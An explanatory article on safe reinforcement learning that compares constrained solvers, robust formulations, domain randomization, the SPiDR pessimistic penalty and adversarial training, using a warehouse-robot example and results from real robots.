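# Safe reinforcement learning: what safety at deployment assumes about training, and which methods need a simulator, an adversary or extra data

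## What does "safe" mean in reinforcement learning, and when must it hold?

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a program to do a task well while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. Typical applications are robots, self-driving cars and mobile-phone networks, where a program that learns by trial and error can break equipment, cut off customers or injure people.

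*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) identifies four meanings of "safe": steady performance when conditions vary, respect for set constraints, an objective that matches what people actually want, and a way for people to step in. Recent technical work is mostly about constraints. The general definition that the review builds on requires constraints to hold "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" matters because a policy can be safe in deployment after unsafe training, and safe training can also produce a policy that is unsafe in deployment.

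### Reinforcement learning in outline

A reinforcement learning problem has an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent acts on. For example, the agent might control a warehouse robot that carries bins between shelves. At each time step, the agent observes a state *s* (the robot's position, speed and load) and picks an action *a* (a steering and motor command). It then receives a reward *r*, a number such as one point per delivered bin, and the environment moves to a next state *s′*. The transition model *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which the agent usually does not know, gives the probability of each next state. For the robot, it represents the physics of the wheels, floor and load. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, often a neural network. A rollout is a step-by-step record of one run of a policy.

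The agent aims for a high total reward over the whole rollout. Researchers usually discount that total by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a bin delivered ten steps from now counts about a third as much as a bin delivered at once.

To choose well now, the agent needs an estimate of what follows. The Q function, a kind of value function, supplies it: *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected discounted total after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. Learning algorithms do not have to wait for the end of a rollout to estimate it, because the value of the present equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. That sum,

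$$r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right],$$

is the Bellman target, and training moves the current estimate of *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards it. Many algorithms keep past transitions in a replay buffer and reuse them, so that one expensive step in the world serves for many updates.

The agent is never told the right action, so it has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Bista (2026) illustrates the difficulty in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*: a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world, and a medical system cannot test dangerous treatments at random.

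### A budget for harm

The usual way to bring safety into this scheme is to count harm separately from success. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost *c*(*s*, *a*) to the reward, for instance 1 whenever the robot hits a shelf, and sets a safety budget *B*. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) In the notation of Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, the problem is

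$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{p,r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{p,c}(\pi) \le B,$$

where

$$J_{p,r}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad J_{p,c}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The subscript *p* indicates that both totals depend on the transition model, so a policy's expected cost is defined only for a particular environment.

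A designer could subtract collisions from the reward instead, but would have to guess how many bins should offset one broken shelf. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that a separate budget also stops the agent from accepting harmful behaviour in exchange for high performance.

The constraint is still fairly weak, because it applies to an average. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 0.1 collisions per shift. A robot that hits nothing in 99 shifts and ten shelves in the hundredth meets it exactly. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez list stricter constraints, some that cap the probability of a large total cost and others that limit the cost at every step. Deep reinforcement learning still commonly constrains the expected total, so a policy called "safe" in this literature can incur very high costs in some episodes.

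### How the standard solvers work

Lagrangian methods, also known as primal-dual methods, turn the budget into a price. They maximise

$$J_{p,r}(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_{p,c}(\pi) - B\right),$$

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm alternates between two updates. It improves the policy at the current price, then raises λ if the policy is over budget and lowers it if the policy is under. For ordinary CMDPs there is good theory behind this: under mild conditions the priced problem and the constrained problem have the same optimal value, a property known as strong duality.

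The multiplier λ takes time to adjust, though. Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, note that λ can stay above zero for many updates after the policy has come back within budget, so the algorithm keeps cutting cost when it could be raising reward. The results also depend heavily on λ's starting value and how fast it changes. Their alternative, constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), has no multiplier. Each iteration estimates the Q functions for reward and cost, uses them to estimate the policy's expected cost, and compares that with the budget plus a small tolerance. If the policy is within that limit, the next update raises reward; otherwise, it only reduces the violated cost. Xu and colleagues prove that the constraint violation shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* updates, against 1/*T*^(1/4) for an earlier primal-dual method. Constants aside, getting the error down to a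 tenth takes 100 updates at the faster rate and 10,000 at the slower.

CRPO can start from a policy that violates the safety constraints. This is convenient in a simulator, but on a warehouse floor the early rollouts may do damage.

Constrained policy updates try to keep every intermediate policy near the limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, let each new policy differ only slightly from the last, within a "trust region" of size δ, and choose the best policy in that region whose predicted cost fits the budget. The prediction can be wrong, but they prove a bound on how wrong:

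$$J_{c}(\pi_{k+1}) \le B + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from using the new policy instead of the old one to choose a single action. The bound is loose when the agent looks far ahead. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted overshoot is about 1,400 times ε, so even an ε of 0.001 allows an excess of 1.4 collisions on a budget of 0.1. This is a worst case, and Achiam and colleagues report that the method enforced its constraints well in simulated robot locomotion. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) report in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* that their method enforces constraints more closely and performs better than existing methods of this kind. This counts against the common belief that strictness during training must lower the final reward.

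### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

Deployment-time safety means that the finished policy keeps its budget where people use it. Training-time safety, or safe exploration, means that the agent keeps its budget while it is still learning. Wendl and colleagues write the training-time requirement as a condition on every policy the agent runs, from the first episode to the last:

$$J_{p,c}(\pi_n) \le B \quad \text{for every episode } n = 1, \dots, N.$$

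Poor performance along the way is acceptable under this condition, but overspending is not.

The warehouse robot shows how much the two requirements can differ. If it learns in a simulator, collisions during training do no harm, so only the finished policy's behavior on the real floor matters. If it learns on the floor itself, collisions during training are real. Even the strict condition above permits some of them. With a budget of 0.1 expected collisions per shift, a thousand training shifts can produce up to a hundred expected collisions without any single policy exceeding its limit.

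Methods tend to ensure safety either during training or at deployment, but not both. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng) compares constrained reinforcement learning with intervention layers, which replace dangerous actions before they reach the motors. Constrained learning produces a policy that is safe at deployment, but the agent is not safe during training. An intervention layer protects the agent while it learns but does not guarantee that the policy will be safe without the layer. Safe exploration has a separate literature, and its methods have their own prerequisites.

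### Safe in which environment

The claim that constrained learning is safe at deployment assumes that the deployment environment behaves like the training environment. The replay buffer holds transitions from the training environment, so the Q function for cost describes that environment, and the solver checks the budget only against that estimate. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that all the main families of solver aim to satisfy the cost constraint in the one CMDP that the agent trained in.

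Small physical changes can make a safe policy exceed its budget. Suppose the robot passes ten tight corners per shift and clips a shelf at one corner in a hundred, which gives 0.1 expected collisions and meets the budget. If a polished floor makes it clip a shelf at three corners in a hundred, the same policy gives 0.3. Optimisation makes this worse because a faster route usually carries more risk, so a solver that maximises reward tends to use the whole budget and leave no margin for a slippery floor. Ageing equipment and mechanical faults have the same effect, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes. In experiments, standard safe policies often exceed their budgets in altered test environments.

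The robust CMDP replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of possible ones:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \inf_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_{p,r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_{p,c}(\pi) \le B.$$

The policy must maximize its worst-case reward while keeping its worst-case cost within the budget. The two worst cases may occur in different environments. For example, a heavy load may slow deliveries most, while a wet floor causes the most collisions. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) and *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) introduced this formulation. If the set contains only one transition model, the problem is an ordinary CMDP again, as *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) explains. The guarantee covers only the environments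 in the set, so someone has to decide how large the set should be. If it is too small, it may leave out the real warehouse, and if it is too large, there may be no way to meet the budget except to keep the robot parked.

The shape of the uncertainty set matters as well as its size. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treats the worst case as a game against an opponent, "Nature", who picks the transition model, and gives a small example without costs. An agent chooses repeatedly between two actions, one leading to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0. The uncertainty set contains two environments that differ only in which action is the good one. Without memory, the agent can do no better than toss a coin each time, which gives a value of about 2.4 at γ = 0.9. If the agent remembers its first result, it can tell which environment it is in and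 achieve a value of about 4.3 in either.

Most algorithms give up this advantage for the sake of computation. They assume rectangularity, which means that Nature may choose the worst transition separately for every state and action. In the example, Nature could then make both actions bad at once, and every policy would be worth zero. In return the worst case breaks down into single steps, and the Bellman target for cost needs only one change:

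$$c(s,a) + \gamma \sup_{q \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim q}\left[V_c(s')\right],$$

where *q* is a probability distribution over next states, 𝒫(*s*, *a*) holds the distributions Nature may choose from after action *a* in state *s*, and *V_c*(*s′*) is the expected future cost from the next state. Methods for robust safety differ largely in how they find, or approximate, that worst next step.

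The standard solvers do not carry over unchanged either. Ma and colleagues construct a robust CMDP with two states and two actions in which strong duality fails, so the Lagrangian dual and the constrained problem have different optimal values. A Lagrangian method may therefore miss the best safe policy, though they note that it may still find it in some cases. Their algorithm adapts CRPO, which does not use a Lagrange multiplier.

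### Three kinds of not knowing

An uncertainty set can represent different kinds of uncertainty, which call for different remedies. Queeney and Benosman distinguish three. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about how the deployment environment will behave, and it remains after training. For example, nobody knows in March what the floor will be like in November. Epistemic uncertainty is estimation error, which more data would reduce. The robot has crossed the loading ramp only twice, so its predictions there are poor, and twenty more crossings would improve them. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance within a single environment, such as a wheel that slips on one turn in fifty however well the agent knows the floor.

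Uncertainty from estimation error and uncertainty about how the environment will change are easy to confuse, because the sets that describe them can both be written as 𝒫. Grand-Clément builds uncertainty sets from confidence intervals around observed transition frequencies. These sets describe estimation error, so they are wider where there are fewer observations. Wendl and colleagues likewise keep a set of plausible models that narrows as the robot gathers experience. But a set meant to cover next winter's floor should not narrow just because the robot has driven another thousand laps on this summer's floor. Treating one kind of uncertainty as the other leads to false confidence.

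### Simulators, generative models and learned models

Three things can replace the real environment, and each is sometimes called a "model". A simulator is a program that people write to imitate the real system. An engineer can run it, reset it and often adjust it, for instance by lowering the friction of the floor. A generative model, in theoretical papers, returns a sampled next state for any state and action the learner asks about, including states the agent has never reached. (The term is unrelated to programs that generate text or images.) A simulator can serve as a generative model if the user can place the system in any state at will. A physical warehouse cannot, because the robot has to drive to a corner before it can find out what happens there. A learned model is a predictor that an algorithm fits to collected data. It doesn't require an engineer to write down the physics, but its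 accuracy depends on the data, and it tends to be least accurate in the places the robot has avoided, which may well be the dangerous ones.

A simulator's errors come from its makers' assumptions. Wendl and colleagues allow for these errors by assuming a known bound on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulator's predictions and the real system's behaviour. Justifying that bound requires evidence from outside the simulator.

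### What a method may need while it collects data

Some methods need an adjustable simulator, in which the agent can practise under many frictions, masses and motor strengths. Others train against an adversary, a second learned agent that pushes the robot or corrupts its commands during rollouts. Methods for learning on the real system often start from a known safe policy, which may be slow and clumsy, or from a model of the dynamics accurate enough to predict danger. Recorded data from past operation let an agent learn without acting, provided the records cover the situations that matter. A human supervisor can block dangerous actions or judge the agent's behaviour, but only while they can stay attentive. Many methods also assume resets between rollouts, which are easy in a simulator but require manual work in a warehouse, such as picking up bins.

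## What does training across many simulated worlds require, and does it make deployment safe?

Domain randomization trains an agent in many versions of the warehouse by randomly changing a simulator's physical parameters between rollouts. No simulator matches the real floor exactly, but a policy that copes with hundreds of simulated floors may cope with the real one too. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) calls the technique the de facto tool for moving policies from simulation to robots, but also finds that policies trained this way often exceed their safety budgets. A policy can complete its task in an unfamiliar environment and still do too much damage.

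### How domain randomization works

Before randomizing anything, an engineer builds a simulator and calibrates it against the physical system so that the randomized versions will cover the real system's behaviour, as *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains. The engineer then chooses which parameters to vary, such as floor friction and load mass, and sets a range for each.

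At the start of a rollout the program draws a value for every chosen parameter, say a friction of 0.4 and a load of 12 kilograms, and usually keeps those values until the rollout ends. The agent does not see them. It drives, collects rewards and costs, and begins the next rollout in a world with different values. The learning algorithm pools the rollouts and improves the policy's average result. With a safety budget *B*, the problem is

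$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\left[J_{p_\xi,r}(\pi)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\left[J_{p_\xi,c}(\pi)\right] \le B,$$

where ξ is one complete setting of the parameters, *p*_ξ is the simulator with that setting, and μ is the distribution from which the program draws. Solvers for ordinary CMDPs can handle this with little change, and many simulators can run in parallel, which explains much of the technique's popularity.

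Domain randomization requires a simulator with adjustable parameters and an engineer who knows which parameters will matter. It needs no data from the real warehouse beyond what is used for calibration. Knowing what to vary is the harder requirement. If the engineer varies friction and load but forgets that motor commands arrive late, the agent may train in a thousand simulated worlds, but none of them will include that delay.

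### Early results on real robots

The name became established through work on camera images. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated pictures. They randomized the textures, lights, camera position and clutter without aiming for realism. They hypothesized that with enough variety in simulation, real images would be just one more variation for the network. On 480 webcam photographs of eight simple shapes, the average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. That was accurate enough for a robot to grasp objects in clutter.

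Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomized the simulator's physics. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. They varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm (from a quarter to four times its normal value), the friction of the puck, the time between actions and the noise in the sensors. The policy was a network with memory, so it could use its recent actions and their effects to adapt to the world it was in. Training took about 100 million simulated steps. They then ran the policies on the real arm, including some trained with one parameter fixed.

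| Policy on the real arm | Success rate | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized, with memory | 0.89 | 28 |
| Mass of the arm's parts fixed | 0.64 | 22 |
| Friction of the puck fixed | 0.48 | 27 |
| Time between actions fixed | 0.29 | 17 |
| No sensor noise | 0.25 | 12 |
| Everything randomized, no memory | 0.67 | 12 |
| Nothing randomized, no memory | 0 | 10 |

Among policies without memory, randomization raised the success rate from 0 to 0.67. The policy with memory kept its success rate of 0.91 when the experimenters attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck. But leaving just one parameter out of the randomization could undo most of the gain. Leaving out timing or sensor noise did the most damage, and these are easier to overlook than mass or friction. There were few trials, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

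The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026) describes a 2018 project in which randomizing the dynamics was not enough to get a four-legged robot walking on real hardware. The engineers first had to build a better model of the motors and then randomized only what they were still unsure about.

Later variants reduce the guesswork in choosing simulator parameters. Automatic domain randomization widens the parameter ranges as the policy improves, and OpenAI used it to train a robot hand that manipulated a physical Rubik's Cube. SimOpt adjusts the parameter distribution until simulated rollouts match real ones. It replaces some of the engineer's knowledge with data from the real system, but collecting that data requires running a policy that may not be safe yet.

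None of these success rates measures harm. An arm that gets the puck to its target nine times in ten may still hit things on the way. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, counts robustness as evidence of safety only when it is explicitly tied to reducing a hazard. Recent theoretical results, summarised in *Learning When to Stop* (2026), bound the sim-to-real gap of uniform domain randomization and establish how efficiently it uses data in linear systems, but they too concern performance rather than whether harm stays within a budget.

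### What the average hides

Suppose the safety budget is 100 and the simulator produces two kinds of floor equally often. A policy has a cost of 180 on slippery floors and 10 on rough ones. Its average is 95, so it passes. If the real floor is slippery, the policy will exceed the budget by 80%.

A solver that maximises reward tends to find such policies, because a low cost on rough floors leaves more of the budget for slippery ones. Adding harmless worlds makes the policy look even safer. With two rough floors for every slippery one, its average cost is 67, although it behaves the same way on slippery floors as before.

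More variety doesn't reliably help either. As and colleagues used domain randomization to train policies for a simulated race car, first varying its throttle parameter between 0.4 and 0.6, then widening the range in steps to 0.1 to 0.9. The policies still exceeded the budget in the test environment, which had more realistic physics.

Small errors that all the simulators share can make a policy exceed its cost budget in reality, even when its average cost across the simulators is within budget. In an example by As and colleagues, every simulator can be arbitrarily close to reality. The agent's first action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every step, or to a state where nothing happens. In simulation, action A leads to the costly state with probability 0.51 and action B with probability 0.50. In reality, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.51. With γ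 = 0.9 and a budget of 4.59, action A exactly meets the budget in simulation and earns more reward than B, so the solver picks it. Its real cost is 4.68. Action B would have been safe, but the simulated data give no reason to choose it. The excess is small because the mismatch is small, and a larger shared error would produce a larger excess.

### Training on the hardest worlds

One response to the averaging problem is to train on the worlds where the policy does worst. In each iteration, *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) draws 240 simulators, runs the policy once in each, and updates the policy on only the fraction ε of rollouts with the lowest total reward. At ε = 0.1, that means 24 rollouts. The algorithm maximises the average reward over this worst fraction, known as conditional value at risk. Training on only the worst rollouts from the beginning made learning unstable,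 so the first iterations use all the rollouts.

Lowering ε from 0.5 to 0.1 made a simulated hopping robot fail badly much less often and reduced its average return by about 2%. Over a grid of test conditions, the average fell from 3,122 to 3,063, while the tenth percentile rose from 1,196 to 2,848.

EPOpt ranks rollouts by reward and has no separate safety budget. The same idea applied to cost would catch the slippery floor, since the worst half of the simulated floors averages a cost of 180. The approach still depends on varying the right parameters in training. When Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a policy with the robot's mass fixed, it withstood a broad range of masses in testing, but a narrower range than when mass had varied in training. They also let the algorithm use rollouts from the target environment to correct its distribution of simulators. It found a good policy after 11 such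 episodes, though the target was itself a simulator.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) takes the worst case at each step instead of over whole rollouts, and also tests a softer version that takes the average. Both beat ordinary training in nine simulated domains with altered physics. A follow-up, *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, adds the safety constraint. Its agent acts only in the unaltered simulator, but after every action the program also computes where that action would have led in three altered copies, for example with different pole lengths. The Bellman target for reward then uses whichever of these next states has the lowest estimated future reward, and the target for cost uses the one with the highest estimated future cost.

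This method needs more from a simulator than domain randomization does, because each altered copy must be able to start from whatever state the agent has just reached. Engineers also have to choose the copies by hand, and the paper relies on them knowing their systems well enough to do so.

In tests on altered environments not used in training, the average overshoot (how far cost exceeded its limit) fell from 0.18 to 0.10 with one learning algorithm and from 0.19 to 0.10 with another. Average reward also rose. But the limits in the four tasks the paper describes in detail were only 0.1 or 0.115, so an overshoot of 0.10 is still large. In a walking task, the method kept cost far below the limit, which suggests that it was more cautious than necessary. The softer version did nearly as well overall, with an overshoot of 0.12, but got worse when the physics changed a lot.

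### SPiDR: charging for disagreement

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", keeps the average and changes the cost. It charges the agent extra for actions whose results the simulators disagree about. The justification begins with a bound on the real cost. Write *p*\* for the real environment and *D*(*p*_ξ, *p*\*)(*s*, *a*) for the distance between the next states that a simulator predicts and those that really occur. As and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the predicted states, on average, to turn them into the real ones. They prove that

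$$J_{p^*,c}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J_{p_\xi,c}(\pi)\right] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[D(p_\xi,p^*)(s,a)\right].$$

The first term on the right is the average cost in simulation, which domain randomization already controls. The second is an allowance for mismatch, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. *L* is the most that expected future cost can change when the state moves by one unit.

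The proof compares the simulator with reality one step at a time. From each visited state, the simulator moves the robot to one place and reality would have moved it to another. If the two places are a distance *D* apart, the expected future costs from them differ by at most *L* × *D*. Adding up these differences over a discounted rollout gives the factor γ/(1 − γ).

That factor magnifies small errors. Suppose moving the warehouse robot by a metre changes its expected future collisions by at most one, so *L* = 1. With γ = 0.99, an average mismatch of one millimetre per step adds 0.099 to the bound, nearly all of a budget of 0.1 collisions.

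If the allowance is part of the cost, a policy that meets the budget in simulation must also meet it in reality. As and colleagues therefore replace the cost *c* with

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{\xi}\, D(p_\xi,p^*)(s,a).$$

The maximum uses the worst simulator at each state and action, and the penalties accumulate over the rollout, so the total penalty is at least as large as the bound requires. Computing it requires data from the real system, because both *L* and *D* depend on *p*\*.

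The practical algorithm substitutes a quantity that simulation can supply. It asks *n* randomized simulators to predict the next state from the same state and action, and adds up the variance of their predictions over the components of the state:

$$v(s,a) = \sum_{j} \operatorname{Var}\left(s'_{1,j}, \dots, s'_{n,j}\right).$$

Here *s′*_{*i*,*j*} is component *j* of the next state that simulator *i* predicts. The agent's cost becomes *c*(*s*, *a*) + λ*v*(*s*, *a*), where the weight λ sets how pessimistic training is.

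On a straight aisle, simulators with different frictions predict nearly the same position for the warehouse robot, so *v* is close to zero. At a fast corner, half of them might predict that it holds its line and half that it slides 20 centimetres. The variance is then 0.01 square metres, and with λ = 50 the agent's penalty is half that of a collision. Slowing down brings the predictions closer together and removes most of the penalty.

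Training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw *N* parameter settings for rollouts and, for each of them, *n* further settings for checking predictions.
2. In each rollout, let the policy choose an action and let that rollout's simulator produce the next state.
3. From the same starting state and action, let the *n* checking simulators each predict a next state, and compute *v*.
4. Record the reward and the penalised cost, then continue the rollout from the state that its own simulator produced.
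5. Pass the recorded rollouts to any CMDP solver, such as CRPO or a Lagrangian method.

The method differs from ordinary domain randomization only in the cost it records. It needs the same adjustable simulator, plus the ability to start several copies from the same state.

The penalty measures how much the simulators' predictions of the robot's position differ, even when there is nothing to hit. An agent may therefore avoid an open area that is safe but hard to predict. If the simulators are themselves random, that randomness also adds to the variance, so *v* does not separate uncertainty about the floor from chance.

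### What the safety theorem assumes

As and colleagues prove that any policy that solves the penalised problem keeps its budget in the real environment. The theorem assumes that such a policy exists. If the penalty is so large that no policy can meet the budget, the simulator needs improving, or the agent needs to learn safely on the real system. The theorem also requires the mismatch between each simulator and reality to be finite, and expected future cost to change smoothly enough with the state that some finite *L* exists. The smoothness assumption is plausible for a car drifting gradually towards a wall. It is less plausible for a robot at the top of a staircase, where a centimetre can make the difference between standing and falling, so *L* would have to be enormous.

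The theorem covers the exact penalty. To cover λ*v*, As and colleagues need further assumptions: states stay within a bounded region, the simulators' predictions always have some minimum spread, and the real dynamics lie within a distance ε of the randomized mixture. They measure this last distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if reality can produce a next state that the mixture cannot. Under these assumptions they show that, with high probability,

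$$\max_{\xi} D(p_\xi,p^*)(s,a) \;\le\; k_1\, v(s,a) + k_2\,\varepsilon + r_n,$$

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ depend on the problem and *r*_*n* is the error from sampling only *n* simulators. That error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, but the term in ε does not shrink at all. If every simulator omits the same patch of oil, a million of them will agree with one another and all be wrong. The penalty still bounds the mismatch if λ is large enough, because the minimum spread keeps *v* above zero.

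Simulation alone cannot determine how large λ must be. Suppose the robot could enter either of two real warehouses, one that closely resembles the simulators and another with oil on the floor. The second needs a larger λ, but the simulated data are identical in both cases, so we cannot calculate from them which warehouse the robot will enter.

In practice, As and colleagues first measure the typical size of *v* in simulation and choose λ so that the penalty is about as large as the ordinary cost. They then deploy the policy trained with the largest λ in a candidate range. To recover performance, they lower λ over further real trials until the measured cost comes close to the budget. The first deployment is safe if the starting λ was high enough, and choosing that value requires judging how good the simulator is. The policy trains entirely in simulation, but λ was tuned partly on the same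 robots used in the tests.

### How SPiDR performed against domain randomization

As and colleagues tested SPiDR and domain randomization on two real machines. The first was a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving an arena. The cost of a collision grew with the car's kinetic energy. In five real trials, SPiDR kept within the cost budget, while domain randomization far exceeded it, although it had met the budget in simulation. SPiDR also completed the task better, because its slower driving kept the car from overshooting the goal.

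A simpler remedy is to train with a smaller budget and hope that the margin covers the mismatch between the simulator and reality. As and colleagues tried this on the car. It reduced the real cost, but even a training budget of zero did not bring the cost within the limit. The solver could not find a policy that met that budget in simulation. A smaller budget also imposes the same caution everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

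The second machine was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn. The cost was the number of time steps in which any joint moved too close to the end of its range, where the legs can strike each other. Over ten trials per policy, SPiDR met the budget and domain randomization did not. Both lost a similar amount of reward in the move from simulation to hardware, so SPiDR's extra safety came with little additional loss of reward. The result held when As and colleagues switched to a different learning algorithm and solver.

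SPiDR's policies also completed all their Go1 trials without falling, but ten trials give little evidence about rare accidents. A policy that falls in one run out of four would still complete ten runs without falling about 6% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a single finished policy falls less than once in a hundred runs takes about 300 runs without a fall.

The simulated tests covered six tasks and used a second simulator in place of the real world. In five of them, the test environment varied something that training had held fixed, such as the length of a pole or the friction of the floor. In the sixth, a race car was trained with a simple steering model and tested with realistic tyre forces. SPiDR met the budget in all six tasks. Domain randomization and training in a single simulator failed to meet it in any of them.

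This result is encouraging because the parameters that later changed had been the same in every training simulator. A likely explanation is that unstable situations are sensitive to changes in almost any parameter. In a pole-balancing task, *v* was highest when the pole was nearly upright, where small changes in motor strength or pole length have large effects. Disagreement among simulators that differ in one parameter can therefore show where a change in another would cause trouble. This need not hold for everything the simulators leave out, and the patch of oil remains a problem.

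As and colleagues also compared the total penalty with the gap between training cost and test cost. The penalty was larger in all six tasks, though only slightly in one with a walking humanoid. This check requires access to the test environment, so nobody could run it before a first real deployment.

On three walking and balancing tasks from the simulated benchmarks (a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid), As and colleagues tested SPiDR with 1 to 128 checking simulators. With eight or more, SPiDR satisfied the safety constraint on all three tasks, and using up to 32 increased training time only slightly. With a single simulator, the variance is zero and SPiDR reduces to domain randomization.

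### Other routes to safe transfer in 2026

Some mismatches are easier to bound than others. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, study the gap that arises when engineers simplify a simulator on purpose. A drone's movement depends on its tilt, but its tilt does not depend on where it is. They train a policy in a reduced model where the drone takes on any requested tilt at once. On the full system, a separate low-level controller tries to follow the requests and lags a little behind. The probability that the drone stays in its safe region for the whole flight is then at least

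$$1 - \delta - \frac{K}{1-\alpha}\left(e_0 + \beta M\right).$$

Here δ is the risk allowed in the reduced model, *e*₀ is the initial error in tilt, and *M* bounds the total change in the requested tilt over the flight. The controller determines α, the share of the error that remains after each step, and β, the error that each change in the requested tilt adds. *K* measures how strongly an error in tilt affects the drone's next position. With δ = 0.05, *K* = 0.1, α = β = 0.5, no initial error and *M* = 1, the guarantee is 85%. Doubling *M* to allow twice as much manoeuvring lowers the guarantee to 75%.

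This is a stricter safety requirement than a limit on average cost. An engineer can also study the low-level controller separately from the learned policy. Tests on a drone navigation task confirmed that safety depends on how well the controller tracks its instructions. But the theorem assumes that the reduced model predicts the drone's movement correctly whenever the tilt is right. An error in the drone's simulated weight could violate that assumption, and the bound does not account for such an error.

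Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, argue that domain randomization leaves safety risks when reality contains effects that nobody modelled, and that worst-case training gives up too much performance. Their agent infers which environment it is in. A network trained in randomized simulators summarises recent transitions as a short list of numbers describing the environment, and the policy receives this summary along with the state.

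They prove that, without such information, no amount of training can eliminate a policy's losses when two environments require different actions in the same state. If the wrong action loses at least a given amount in each environment, any single policy loses at least half that amount in one of them. Grand-Clément's coin-tossing agent had the same problem until it could remember its first result.

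At deployment the summary is unreliable at first, because the agent has seen few real transitions. Han and Feng's agent therefore starts by giving more weight to bad outcomes, and reduces that weight as the summary improves. This makes better use of the real environment than a policy fixed in advance, but the agent must act there before it knows what the floor is like.

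## What does training against an adversary require?

Domain randomization produces hard cases only by chance, whereas adversarial reinforcement learning trains a second agent, the adversary, to find them. The warehouse robot learns to deliver bins while the adversary learns to make it fail. The engineer no longer has to list everything that might go wrong, but has to let the adversary interfere with the robot thousands of times, as harmfully as it can.

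### Forces on the body

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats modelling errors as extra forces. If a walking robot's floor has more friction than expected, the effect is the same as adding a force at the feet that opposes the motion. An agent that withstands pushes of a given strength may therefore cope with errors in friction and mass that nobody listed in advance.

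They treat training as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. At each step the agent picks an action *a* with its policy μ, the adversary picks a force *d* with its own policy ν, and the simulator uses both to compute the next state. The agent receives the reward *r* and the adversary receives −*r*. The agent's problem is

$$\max_{\mu}\; \min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t, d_t)\right].$$

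Training alternates between updating the agent on a batch of rollouts while the adversary's policy stays fixed, and updating the adversary while the agent's policy stays fixed. If the adversary never learned, the agent could overfit to its fixed policy.

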